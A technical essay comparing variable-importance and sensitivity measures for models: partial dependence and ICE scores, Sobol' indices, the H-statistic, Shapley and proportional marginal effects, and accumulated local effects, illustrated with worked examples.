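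Both packages report standard deviations. For an independent numeric input, squaring the reported score and dividing it by the variance of the model's predictions gives a first-order index, provided the grid points follow the input's distribution.

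## The case for counting interactions

An input can change the output in every case and still have a flat partial dependence curve, because opposite effects cancel in the average. Critics of the ranking therefore want an input's score to include its interactions with other inputs. The total index includes them, as do newer scores computed from ICE curves.

### Two inputs with flat curves

Palar and colleagues illustrate the problem with the three-input function adapted from Goldstein and colleagues, whose inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A compact way to write it is

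y = 0.2X_1 + 5sX_2, where s is +1 if X_3 is positive and −1 otherwise

The partial dependence curve of X_1 is a line with slope 0.2. The X_2 term changes from −5X_2 to +5X_2 when X_3 becomes positive. The curve for X_2 is flat because these two slopes cancel on average, and the curve for X_3 is flat because X_2 averages zero. Partial dependence variance therefore ranks X_1 first and gives X_2 and X_3 the same score as an input that isn't in the formula.

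The first term of the function contributes about 0.013 to the output variance, and the second contributes 25/3, or about 8.33.

| | X_1 | X_2 | X_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence variance | 0.013 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order index | 0.0016 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 0.0016 | 0.9984 | 0.9984 |

The top-ranked input accounts for 0.16% of the output variance. The interaction between the other two accounts for the rest.

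The ranking is still correct for choosing a single input to measure. Learning X_1 removes 0.16% of the variance, while learning X_2 alone removes none on average because the sign of its effect remains unknown. But an engineer who can measure two inputs should choose X_2 and X_3, which together remove 99.84%, since any pair that includes X_1 removes only 0.16%.

The curves are exactly flat here only because X_3 is positive half of the time and X_2 averages zero. Partial cancellation also occurs in models fitted to real data. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to the Boston housing data and found that the partial dependence curve for the age of the homes fell only slightly. The ICE curves mostly rose in tracts where homes had more rooms than the median and fell in the others. The resulting differences in predicted value reached about 14% of the range of observed values.

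### The cost of dropping an input

Analysts often want to know which inputs they can leave out of a model. *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) showed that an input's total index is the smallest relative squared error that any approximation can achieve without that input.

To see why, let g be any function of the inputs other than X_j. Its mean squared error as an approximation to f splits into two parts:

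E[(f − g)²] = E[Var(f | X_−j)] + E[(E[f | X_−j] − g)²]

There is no cross term because f − E[f | X_−j] averages zero at every fixed value of the other inputs. The first part is the same for every g. The second part is zero when g is the conditional average E[f | X_−j], so this choice minimizes the error and leaves only the first part. Dividing this minimum error by Var(f) gives T_j.

The best possible R² without an input is therefore 1 − T_j. In the example, it is 0.9984 without X_1 and 0.0016 without X_2 or X_3. Hart and Gremaud point out that this limit also applies to any surrogate trained without the input. More runs or a more flexible model can reduce the error to T_j but not below it.

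A simpler way to drop an input is to fix it at one value. The error is again at least T_j and can be much larger. If the engineer fixes X_2 at 0, the squared error is 0.998 times the output variance. At X_2 = 1 it is 3.99 times the output variance, which is far worse than always predicting the average output. For independent inputs, fixing X_j at a value drawn at random from its distribution gives an error of 2T_j on average. A total index of 0.01 is therefore reassuring, because fixing the input at a typical value gives an error of about 2% of the output variance.

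When the inputs are independent, total indices also limit the error from dropping several inputs at once. The total index of a group, meaning the smallest relative error possible without any of its members, is at most the sum of the members' total indices. Dropping ten inputs with total indices of 0.002 each therefore loses at most 2% of the output variance, if the analyst uses the best function of the remaining inputs. First-order indices don't limit the error in this way. X_2 and X_3 both have first-order indices of zero, yet dropping either one loses almost all of the variance, so a flat partial dependence curve does not justify dropping an input.

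### Measuring each ICE curve before averaging

The cancellation happens when the analyst averages the ICE curves, so one remedy is to measure how much each curve varies first and then average those measurements. Greenwell and Boehmke described this option in a 2020 article on their *vip* package, and thought it "probably safest to always use ICE curves" for the score. The package's help page for version 0.4.1, *Variance-based variable importance* on R Documentation, still lists it.

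Palar and colleagues extended the idea in December 2025. They compute the standard deviation of the ICE curve of X_j for each background case and use the mean of these standard deviations as the importance score. They also report the spread, their standard deviation across cases, which shows how unevenly the input acts.

In the example, every ICE curve for X_1 has slope 0.2 and therefore a standard deviation of 0.2/√3, or 0.115. The curves for X_2 have slopes of +5 or −5, but the sign doesn't affect the standard deviation, which is 5/√3, or 2.887, for all of them. Each ICE curve for X_3 is a step up or down of height 10|X_2|, with a standard deviation of 5|X_2|. Across the curves, these standard deviations have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.443.

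With 10,000 ICE curves, Palar and colleagues obtained mean scores of 0.116, 2.908 and 2.505 for X_1, X_2 and X_3, with spreads of 0, 0 and 1.449. The small excess in the first two means is about what an evenly spaced grid of 200 points would cause. The score ranks X_1 last instead of first. It also separates X_2 from X_3, which have equal total indices.

The separation comes from the order of two operations. For any set of numbers, the square of the mean plus the square of the spread equals the mean of the squares. Here that is the average variance of the ICE curves, and it is the same for both inputs:

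- X_2: 2.887² + 0² = 8.33
- X_3: 2.5² + 1.443² = 8.33

X_2 has an equally strong effect in every case, while the effect of X_3 is large when X_2 is far from zero and negligible when X_2 is near zero. Averaging standard deviations gives less weight to large effects than averaging variances does, so X_3 gets a lower score than X_2.

The mean score describes the average size of an input's effect, but it can mislead an analyst who is choosing which input to drop. Suppose that the ICE curves of one input, the setting of a safety valve, have a standard deviation of 10 in 1% of cases and are flat in the rest, while those of a second input have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every case. The average variances are 1 and 0.25, so the valve setting ranks higher on the total index. The mean scores are 0.1 and 0.5, so an analyst who relied on them would wrongly drop the valve setting.

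Palar and colleagues also list the average absolute SHAP value of each input. SHAP values divide each prediction among the inputs by the Shapley rule. X_1 contributes 0.2X_1, which has an average size of 0.1. Knowing only X_2 or only X_3 does not change the expected prediction, so the rule gives each of them half of 5sX_2, which has an average size of 1.25. X_2 and X_3 therefore tie, as they do under the total index. The paper incorrectly prints 0.552, 1.750 and 0.750 for the three inputs, which would support placing X_2 above X_3.

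### How the scores are related

For independent inputs, the mean ICE score always lies between the square roots of the two variances:

√(first-order variance) ≤ mean ICE standard deviation ≤ √(total variance)

Let c(x, z) be the ICE curve for a background case z minus the curve's own average over X_j. The root mean square of c(x, z) over X_j is the standard deviation of the ICE curve, D(z). The average of c(x, z) over all cases z is the partial dependence curve minus its own average.

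The left-hand inequality follows from Minkowski's inequality, which states that the root mean square of an average of curves is at most the average of their root mean squares. For the curves c(x, z), this means that the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve is at most the average of D(z). The two are equal when the curves rise and fall together, but the standard deviation is smaller when they oppose each other.

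The right-hand inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the square of the mean of D(z) is at most the mean of D(z)². If X_j is independent of the other inputs, D(z)² is the variance of the output when every input except X_j is known, so its mean is E[Var(f | X_−j)], which is the total variance. Independence is needed because an ICE curve runs over the whole distribution of X_j whatever the other inputs are, and this is the same as the distribution of X_j given the other inputs only when X_j is independent of them.

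Palar and colleagues prove the left-hand inequality for functions that are finite sums of products, which include all polynomials and therefore the polynomial chaos surrogates they use. They conjecture that it holds more generally. By Minkowski's inequality, it holds for every function with finite variance, including neural networks and tree ensembles.

Averaging the variances of the ICE curves, instead of their standard deviations, gives the total variance exactly. An analyst who has drawn partial dependence curves already has the ICE curves, and can get both indices without evaluating the model again. If only the total indices are needed, two random points on each ICE curve are enough, because half the average squared difference between them also estimates the total variance. Hart and Gremaud count N × (inputs + 1) evaluations for all the total indices together, far fewer than the curves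 need.

The inequalities also show that the mean ICE score can miss an interaction. It can equal the standard deviation of an input's partial dependence curve even when the input interacts with others, although Palar and colleagues suggest that equality means there are no interactions. In the product example, Y = X_1 × X_2, every ICE curve for X_1 is a rising line, so nothing cancels in the average and both scores are 0.144, yet the interaction accounts for a seventh of the output variance. The spread of the ICE scores detects this interaction because the lines have different slopes. In the three-input example, however, the spread misses the interaction. It is zero for X_2 because all the curves are equally steep, a problem Palar and colleagues warn about. The difference between the average ICE variance and the partial dependence variance avoids both problems, since it equals the variance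 of all interactions that involve the input.

Another of their diagnostics is the correlation between each ICE curve and the partial dependence curve. If these correlations vary widely, the average curve is a poor guide to individual cases. The measure detects only changes of shape, so every correlation in the product example is 1. The correlation is undefined when the partial dependence curve is flat, so Palar and colleagues skip inputs whose partial dependence score is below 0.5% of the mean ICE score. Sampling error makes this threshold unreliable. With 10,000 independently drawn background cases, the estimated partial dependence score for X_2 in the example would exceed it about 62% of the time, even though the true curve is flat.

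### Finding the interacting pairs

A large total index for X_2 does not show which input it interacts with. The best-known measure for pairs is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built from partial dependence. If two inputs do not interact, their joint partial dependence surface is the sum of their separate curves, once all of these have been shifted to average zero. H² is the share of the surface's variance that the sum fails to reproduce:

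H_jk² = Σ(PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k)² / Σ PD_jk²

Both sums run over the observed cases. When the inputs are independent, the numerator measures the variance of the pair's interaction term, and the denominator measures that variance plus the variances of the two one-input terms. H² is 1/7 for the product example and 1 for X_2 and X_3 in the three-input example.

Friedman and Popescu also define a version for one input, X_j, against all the others. It compares the model with the sum of two partial dependence functions, one for X_j and one for all the remaining inputs jointly. With independent inputs, it equals T_j − S_j.

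A strong main effect can hide an interaction in the pairwise version of H². *REPID* (2022), which presents a method for finding regions with similar effects, shows that the main effects cancel in the numerator but remain in the denominator. Adding 3X_1 to the product example leaves the interaction term unchanged but lowers H² from 1/7 to 1/151.

The opposite problem arises when both inputs are irrelevant. Their joint surface is then nearly flat, so the denominator of H is close to zero and small errors in the fitted model can produce a high ratio. This probably explains why H performed worse than the pairwise score of Greenwell and colleagues on the Friedman function.

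In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) repeated the exercise with a random forest and 1,000 observations from the same function. H was correctly high for X_1 and X_2, but it also showed strong interactions among the inactive inputs. Most of these false interactions disappeared when they left out the denominator and used the square root of the average numerator. Greenwell and colleagues' comparison is therefore evidence against the scaling of H more than against its method of finding interactions.

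Friedman and Popescu had anticipated part of the problem and advised computing H only for inputs that matter to the model. They also proposed dividing by the variance of the model's predictions for analysts interested in the most influential interactions. For independent inputs, this gives the share of output variance due to the pair's interaction term.

H detects the pure interaction between two coins that Greenwell and colleagues' score misses. In the three-input example, their score captures the interaction between X_2 and X_3 in only one of the two directions. The standard deviation along X_2 is 2.887 whichever sign X_3 has, so it contributes nothing. The standard deviation along X_3 varies with X_2 and contributes 1.443, so the average is 0.72. Palar and colleagues report 0.771 for this pair and zero for the other two, so the score still identifies the interacting pair.

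H also takes on the order of n² predictions per pair of inputs for n cases, so analysts usually compute it on a small sample. Inglis and colleagues used 30 random observations for a model with 14 inputs, and 20 for one with 17. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) warns that such sampling makes the estimates unstable and that nobody has established which values count as weak or strong. It also notes that H can exceed 1. This is impossible with independent inputs and exact curves, because the numerator is then one part of the denominator, so a value above 1 indicates correlated inputs or estimation error.

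To judge whether a value of H is larger than chance would produce, Friedman and Popescu use a form of bootstrap:

1. Fit an additive model, which has no interactions, to the data.
2. Shuffle its residuals among the cases and add them to its predictions, which gives an artificial data set without interactions.
3. Fit the full model to the artificial data in the same way as to the real data, and compute H.
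4. Repeat this many times and compare the original H with the resulting values.

The test catches false interactions that come from the fitting procedure, but the analyst must refit the model for every artificial data set, which can be impractical for a large model.

Researchers still use H. *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (2026), a study of magnetic field designs for fusion devices, uses it to assess how much information two inputs share about an output, and cautions that strongly correlated inputs can make it misleading. Shared information differs from interaction, however. In the three-input example, X_2 and X_3 are independent, so they share no information about each other, yet their H is 1.

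No pairwise measure can replace the total index, because some interactions involve three or more inputs. Suppose the output is the product of three fair coins scored ±1. Every one-input curve and every two-input surface is then flat, so H is undefined (zero divided by zero) for all three pairs, although each coin has a total index of 1. Friedman and Popescu extend H to triples, but with ten inputs there are 120 triples to check as well as 45 pairs.

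### When first-order indices are enough

Defenders of the simpler ranking can reply that examples like these are extreme and that interactions are often too small to change the order. If the inputs are independent, an analyst can check this from the partial dependence curves alone.

The shares of all the terms in the decomposition add up to 1. Whatever the first-order indices leave over is therefore the combined share of all interactions:

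R = 1 − (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_p)

An input's interactions can account for at most R, the share of variance due to all interactions in the model, so T_j lies between S_j and S_j + R. If one input's first-order index exceeds another's by more than R, its total index must also be larger. For instance, when the first-order indices sum to 0.97, R is 0.03, and the two rankings can differ only in the order of inputs whose first-order indices are within 0.03 of each other.

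To run the check, the analyst adds up the partial dependence variances, divides the sum by the variance of the model's predictions, and subtracts the result from 1 to get R. The three-input example clearly fails, with R = 0.9984. Francom and Nachtsheim's material-strength model is a more typical case, with R between 0.09 and 0.15. Its top input leads the next by 0.60, which is more than R, so it must also have the largest total index. The second and third inputs differ by only 0.05, which is less than R, so the check cannot determine their order.

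The check also shows when it is safe to drop inputs. The smallest relative squared error possible without a group of inputs is the group's total index, which is at most the sum of their first-order indices plus R. If four inputs have nearly flat curves with first-order indices that sum to 0.01, and R is 0.02, the best approximation that omits all four has a relative squared error of at most 0.03.

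If the analyst divides by the variance of noisy observations instead of the variance of the predictions, the noise is counted as interaction and R comes out too high. Using a small background sample is more dangerous. It biases the variance estimates upward, which makes R too low. In the three-input example, with two independently drawn background cases, the expected sum of the variance estimates equals the output variance, so the analyst would on average find R = 0 in a model that is almost pure interaction. With 1,000 cases, the expected sum is only 0.4% of the output variance.

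Palar and colleagues' two engineering studies suggest that the simple partial dependence ranking often finds the main inputs. In a five-input model of the load on a floating wind turbine's tower, wind speed ranked first on both the partial dependence and ICE scores, followed by wind direction and wave height. In a model of the drag on 510 aircraft wing sections, the top four of nine inputs were the same on both scores.

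The scores differed more for the parameters describing the wing section's lower surface. One of them raises drag at positive angles of attack and lowers it at smaller angles, so its average curve is nearly flat. Its partial dependence score makes it look like an obvious input to drop, but its effect at any given angle is larger than that score suggests.

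## The case for dividing the whole output variance

First-order indices leave out interactions, and total indices count each interaction once for every input involved, so neither measure divides the output variance among the inputs. In the three-input example, the first-order indices sum to 0.16% of the variance and the total indices to almost 200%.

Some researchers want scores that are never negative and always sum to the output variance, so that each score can be read as a percentage of it. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, uses such percentages to define fairness. For example, a bank's credit decisions are fair with respect to gender if gender accounts for a negligible share of their variance. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, report Molnar's suggestion that a complete division might even be required where the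 law entitles people to an explanation.

Correlation between inputs makes the output variance harder to divide. If two inputs are identical and the output is their sum, learning either one removes all the variance, so both first-order indices are 1. Once one is known, the other adds nothing, so both total indices are 0. Giving each part of a sum its covariance with the total produces shares that add up to the variance, but some can be negative. Suppose X_1 has a standard deviation of 1, X_2 has one of 3, and their correlation is −0.5. The variance of X_1 + X_2 is 7, of which X_1 gets −0.5 and X_2 gets 7.5. Owen and Prieur object that an input the model ignores, with a share of zero, would then rank above an input the model uses whose share is negative.

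### Averaging over the order of learning

The Shapley effect avoids both problems. Owen proposed it for independent inputs in 2014, and Song, Nelson and Staum extended it to dependent inputs in 2016. It adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the value of a set u of inputs is the variance that learning all of them removes on average:

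val(u) = Var(E[f | X_u])

The empty set has value zero and the full set has value Var(f). Now imagine learning the inputs one at a time, in some order, and crediting each with the increase in value when its turn comes. The Shapley rule averages these credits over all possible orders:

φ_j = average over orders of [val(inputs before j, plus j) − val(inputs before j)]

Dividing φ_j by Var(f) gives the Shapley effect of input j. The credits in any one order of the inputs sum to Var(f), so their averages do too. Learning another input never lowers the explained variance, so no credit is negative. Both results hold even when the inputs are dependent.

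In the product example, Y = X_1 × X_2, learning either input alone removes 3/7 of the output variance, and learning both removes all of it. X_1 therefore gets 3/7 when it is learned first and 4/7 when it is learned second. The average is 1/2, and X_2 gets the same share.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

- The shares sum to the value of the full set.
- Two inputs that add the same value to every set get equal shares.
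- An input that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- If a value function is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs.

Ruess concludes that anyone who accepts these conditions must use Shapley's rule. Mase and colleagues find the second and third compelling but call the fourth, additivity, more debatable. The theorem also assumes a given value function, which measures what a set of inputs is worth, and a different value function leads to different shares.

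### An equal split of each interaction

When the inputs are independent, val(u) is the sum of the variances of all terms in the decomposition whose inputs all belong to u. A term with k inputs adds its variance only when the last of those inputs becomes known. Over all orders, each of the k inputs comes last equally often, so each gets 1/k of the term's variance:

φ_j = sum of Var(f_w) / |w| over all terms w that contain X_j

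where |w| is the number of inputs in the term. X_j keeps its whole one-input term and gets part of each of its interactions, so its Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices. Since an interaction has at least two members, X_j never gets more than half of one. Its Shapley effect is therefore at most (S_j + T_j)/2, and it equals this midpoint if all the interactions of X_j are between pairs.

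This makes the Shapley effect easy to compute for many models. An analyst with a set of ICE curves already has estimates of both indices. If interactions among three or more inputs are negligible, the analyst only needs to average the two indices. The Friedman function's only interaction is between X_1 and X_2, so averaging gives Shapley effects of about 0.348 for X_4, 0.234 each for X_1 and X_2, 0.091 for X_3 and 0.086 for X_5. They sum to 0.993 instead of 1 because the published indices contain sampling error.

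Splitting an interaction's variance equally among its inputs can understate the importance of each one when the interaction is large and involves many inputs. Suppose one input accounts for 30% of the output variance on its own, while three others act only through a joint interaction that accounts for 60%. Each of the three gets 20%, so the first input ranks highest. But dropping any one of the three from the model would remove 60% of the variance, twice as much as dropping the first input. Some proponents of accumulated local effects reject the requirement that the shares add up to the total variance.

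### Correlated inputs and impossible combinations

With only two inputs, the Shapley effect is (S_j + T_j)/2 even if they are correlated, because T_1 is 1 − S_2. Owen and Prieur use this case to show that the Shapley effect still works when some combinations of inputs never occur. In their example, the output is a sea turtle's weight, and the inputs are whether the turtle is carrying eggs and whether it is male. A partial dependence curve for the first input would average in the predicted weight of egg-carrying males.

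Suppose half the turtles are male, a quarter are females with eggs and a quarter are females without. Compared with females without eggs, females with eggs weigh 10 kg more and males weigh 20 kg more. The output variance is 68.75. Learning the sex removes 56.25 of it, and learning only whether there are eggs removes about 2.08. The Shapley effects are therefore 89% for sex and 11% for eggs. The calculation doesn't require a weight for males with eggs, which don't exist.

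Owen and Prieur also show that the effects don't change if the analyst rescales an input or takes its logarithm, and that two inputs that determine each other always get equal shares, even when the model's formula gives one of them a coefficient a million times larger.

However, a Shapley effect is a single number that can't separate interaction from correlation, as Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) warn in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*. If the output is the product of two independent fair coins scored ±1, each coin gets 50%, even though knowing only one doesn't help predict the output. Two inputs also get 50% each if they are exact copies and either one is enough to predict the output.

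### Averaged SHAP values

SHAP values divide the difference between one case's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The value of a set of inputs is the expected prediction given the case's values for those inputs. SHAP values can be negative, and each input's SHAP values average zero over all cases. Analysts who want a global ranking therefore average the absolute or squared SHAP values, but neither average divides the output variance among the inputs.

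With independent inputs, the SHAP value of X_1 is its one-input term plus 1/k of every interaction it has with k − 1 others. In the product example, that is

(x_1 − 1/2)/2 + (x_1 − 1/2)(x_2 − 1/2)/2

The average square of this expression is 13/576. The value for X_2 is the same, so the two sum to 13/288, while the output variance is 14/288. The difference comes from the interaction, because each input gets half of it and squaring turns that half into a quarter. In the three-input example, which is almost pure interaction, the averaged squares sum to only about half the output variance.

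Another problem with absolute values is that one-input terms and interactions can cancel inside them, which *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) points out using the function x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2. If both inputs are fair coins scored ±1, the SHAP value of X_1 is x_1(1 + x_2). This is ±2 when X_2 is 1 and zero when X_2 is −1, so its average absolute value is 1. The average is also 1 for the function x_1 + x_2, even though the interaction accounts for two thirds of the first function's output variance. Adding the interaction raises the variance assigned to X_1 under the Shapley effect from 1 to 3.

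Shapley effects can be built from single cases, but the differences from the average output must be squared before they are divided into shares. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) defines the value of a set of inputs for each case as the squared difference between the expected output given the case's values for those inputs and the overall average output. The average of this value over all cases is Var(E[f | X_u]), so by the additivity condition, the average of the case-level shares is the Shapley effect.

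The variance of an input's SHAP values is still a useful check on whether the input matters at all. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes this check and illustrates it with the function cos(2πx_1) + sin(2πx_2). The SHAP value of X_1 is zero at x_1 = 1/4 but varies elsewhere, so its variance is positive.

### Inputs that the model never uses

Suppose the output is X_1, and the analyst also lists X_2, which isn't in the formula but has a correlation of ρ with X_1. If both are normally distributed with variance 1, learning X_2 removes ρ² of the output variance when X_1 is unknown and nothing when X_1 is already known. The Shapley effect of X_2 is the average of the two, ρ²/2. With a correlation of 0.9, including X_2 in the study gives it 40.5% of the variance and lowers the share of X_1 from 100% to 59.5%, even though the output doesn't depend on X_2.

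Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, consider this a drawback for anyone who wants to know which inputs a model depends on. Researchers had already named it "Shapley's joke".

Defenders reply that X_2 carries information about the output. An engineer who cannot measure X_1 could measure X_2 instead and remove 81% of the variance. In the flood model of Hirono and Goda (2026), *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, the unused inputs are also among the causes of the output. The model draws two uncertain parameters of the river-flow distribution, draws flows from that distribution, and computes the water level from the flows. The parameters don't appear in the water-level formula, but each gets about 0.9% of the output variance, with a standard error of about a third of a percentage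 point.

Mase and colleagues defend such shares on grounds of fairness. A model that doesn't use race can still treat racial groups differently through variables associated with it. They examined predictions for 5,278 defendants from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending without using race. Their method, cohort Shapley, divides a single prediction among the inputs using only observed cases. It gave race a positive contribution to the prediction for every Black defendant and a negative one for every White defendant. They warn that the data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS. They also concede that an unused input is no basis for advising a loan applicant, for example, because changing it wouldn't change the decision.

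Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. A share for an unused input correctly reflects the information that input carries about the output, but it would be wrong to read it as the effect of changing that input on the model's output.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues designed proportional marginal effects to give unused inputs zero while still dividing the whole output variance. They start from a different value function, the total index of a set of inputs. With equal weights for all orders, this function leads back to the Shapley effects. Proportional marginal effects instead weight each order by

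1 / [val(first input) × val(first two inputs) × … × val(all inputs)]

Orders that begin with inputs that have little effect on the model's output therefore get more weight. An unused input has a total index of zero, which would make some weights infinite. Herin and colleagues avoid this by setting aside the largest sets of inputs with zero value and giving a share of zero to any input that belongs to all of these sets.

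For two inputs, proportional marginal effects give X_1 a share of T_1/(T_1 + T_2). If the output equals X_1, and X_2 is correlated with X_1 but unused, T_2 is zero and X_1 gets the whole variance. Only Shapley's rule meets all four conditions. Proportional marginal effects meet the first three but not additivity, because their weights depend on the values.

In another of their examples, the output is X_1 + X_2, where X_1 and X_2 are independent. A third input, X_3, is correlated with X_1 but isn't used to compute the output. With a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley effects are about 30%, 50% and 20%. The proportional marginal effects are 50%, 50% and 0%, whatever the correlation.

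A harder test uses a robot arm with four segments. The inputs are the segment lengths and four joint angles, and the output is the distance from the shoulder to the end of the arm. No segment is longer than the one before it, and the angles are strongly correlated. Herin and colleagues estimated both measures from 2,000 simulated cases.

| Input | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
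| Length 1 | 35.4% | 48.0% |
| Length 2 | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| Length 3 | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| Length 4 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Angle 1 | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| Angle 2 | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Angle 3 | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Angle 4 | 7.2% | 5.5% |

The proportional measure separates the inputs more clearly, and the second angle moves above the second length. In Herin and colleagues' formula, the direction of each segment is the sum of the angles up to that joint, so changing the first angle turns the whole arm around the shoulder and leaves the distance unchanged. The first angle should therefore get zero, although Herin and colleagues find it reassuring that no input does, since all eight appear in the formula. The estimate of 4.9% puts this irrelevant input above two of the lengths.

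The unused input probably failed to get zero because of the estimation method. With a fixed data set, the analyst can't hold seven inputs constant and vary the eighth. Herin and colleagues instead used the six most similar cases, which still differ slightly in the other inputs, so the unused input's estimated total index is positive and the rule for exact zeros never applies. In another of their tests, where they could simulate the inputs under any condition, the unused input got zero.

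Proportional marginal effects can also understate how much learning an input would reduce the output variance. Suppose the output is X_1 + 10X_2 + X_3, where each input has variance 1 and X_2 and X_3 have a correlation of 0.9. Under the formulas of Herin and colleagues, X_3 has a proportional marginal effect of 1% and a Shapley effect of 42%, but learning X_3 alone would remove 83% of the output variance. They recommend reading the two measures together, since an input with a high Shapley effect and a proportional marginal effect of zero matters only through correlation. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) applies both measures to estimates of the radiation dose that organs receive in CT scans. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) continues work on the proportional approach.

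### The cost of many conditional variances

Both measures need a value for every subset of the inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and about 3.6 million orderings, while twenty inputs have over a million subsets. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) reports that a program that goes through every ordering took more than ten minutes for ten inputs, even with exact formulas for the conditional variances. One way to reduce the computation is to average over a random sample of orderings.

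*Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) presents an algorithm that doesn't use orderings of the inputs. For each subset of inputs, it computes the part of the subset's value that smaller subsets don't explain, known as the Möbius inverse, and splits that part equally among the subset's inputs. With independent inputs, these parts are the variances of the terms in the decomposition. The algorithm reduces computation by several orders of magnitude.

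Calculating the values usually takes more computation than the averaging. The direct method draws many settings of the fixed inputs and, for each of them, many settings of the rest. In one test with four inputs, Herin and colleagues used 2,000 settings of the fixed inputs and 300 settings of the rest for each, or 600,000 model evaluations per subset.

*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) describes a method for independent inputs that needs far fewer model runs. The analyst draws two random points and replaces the inputs of the first with those of the second, one at a time and in random order. After each replacement, half the squared change from the original output estimates the total variance of the inputs replaced so far. The change in this estimate at each step is the credit for the input just replaced, for that order. With ten inputs, each repetition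 takes 11 runs, so 1,000 repetitions take 11,000, slightly fewer than the 12,000 for standard Sobol' sampling.

A suitable surrogate removes the need for sampling. For a polynomial chaos expansion with independent inputs, the analyst divides each squared coefficient equally among the inputs in its polynomial. Ruess splits the calculation into a part that depends only on the polynomials, which the analyst computes once, and a part that uses the model's coefficients. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives a closed formula for a Gaussian process built from one-input and interaction terms, and evaluates it in quadratic instead of exponential time.

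Correlated inputs are harder to handle because swapping values between two points creates combinations that don't follow the input distribution, so the analyst has to sample some inputs given the others, for every subset involved. In Hirono and Goda's flood model, it is easy to draw the parameters first and then the flows, but there may be no direct way to fix a flow and draw the parameters that could have produced it.

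Hirono and Goda use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches the required distribution through random steps. They use the same random numbers in the chains for successive subsets, so much of the error cancels when they subtract one subset's value from the next. They correct the bias from stopping early with a second chain that runs one step behind the first. In their flood and material models, sharing the random numbers reduced the variance of the estimated contributions by about 60% to 78%.

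The benefit of the bias correction is less clear. Without it, the average estimates for the two flood parameters were negative, which is impossible for a true Shapley effect. But with about the same number of model evaluations, the uncorrected method had nearly the same overall error in one version of the flood model and a smaller error in the other.

Monteiro and colleagues study rare failures, where the output is 1 if a system fails and 0 otherwise. Existing methods for such outputs typically handle fewer than ten correlated inputs. Plain random sampling also needs about a million runs to estimate a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10%. Their method computes the value of each subset of inputs from probability densities, much as PED-ANOVA does for single hyperparameters, and then averages over sampled orders. It needs only one sample of input combinations that led to failure,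 which the analyst usually has from estimating the failure probability. The same sample provides error bounds without further runs, but the analyst has to estimate densities in many dimensions.

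## The case for accumulated local effects

When inputs are correlated, a partial dependence curve averages in predictions for combinations that rarely occur, such as tiny houses with ten rooms, and no data support those predictions. The conditional average uses only combinations that occur, but it mixes in the effects of other inputs.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems. The analyst moves each case's input by a small amount, records the change in the prediction, and adds up the changes to form a curve. Apley (2016) introduced the method in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, and Apley and Zhu published the journal version in 2020. Zhu and Apley (2025) built importance scores from ALE in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*.

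### Adding up small changes

For a smooth model, the curve is the integral of an average slope:

g_j(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | X_j = z] dz, from the lowest value of X_j up to x

ALE_j(x) = g_j(x) − E[g_j(X_j)]

At each value z, the average covers only those values of the other inputs that occur together with z. The second line shifts the curve so that its average is zero. Tree ensembles have no useful slopes, since their predictions move in steps, so in practice the analyst works with differences:

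1. Cut the input's range into K bins at its quantiles, so that each bin holds about n/K of the n cases.
2. For every case, compute the prediction with the input at the upper edge of its bin and again with the input at the lower edge, leaving the other inputs alone. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest bin upwards.
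5. Subtract the curve's average over all cases.

One of Apley's examples is f = X_1 + X_2², where the two inputs are strongly correlated and lie mostly between 0 and 1. In a bin from X_1 = 0.3 to 0.4, the difference between the predictions at the two edges is 0.1 for every case, because X_2² cancels. The ALE curve therefore has a slope of 1, which is the correct effect of X_1. The conditional average, x + E[X_2² | X_1 = x], rises too steeply because X_2 increases with X_1.

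### The variance of an ALE curve

Zhu and Apley's main-effect score is the variance of an input's ALE curve over that input's distribution. They estimate this variance by weighting each bin by its number of cases, which avoids the distortion that equal weights cause in the 2018 partial dependence score.

When the inputs are independent, the ALE curve has the same variance as the partial dependence curve. The other inputs then have the same distribution in every bin, so the expected difference in a bin is PD_j(upper edge) − PD_j(lower edge). When these differences are added, the terms for the intermediate edges cancel, leaving PD_j(x) minus a constant. In the product example, X_2 averages 1/2 in every bin of X_1, so the ALE curve has a slope of 1/2 and a variance of 1/48, as before.

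If an input enters the model additively, its score also doesn't depend on its correlation with the other inputs. When f = a(X_j) + b(the other inputs), b cancels in every difference, and the variance of the ALE curve is Var(a(X_j)). An input the model doesn't use therefore always scores zero, whereas its Shapley effect can be positive.

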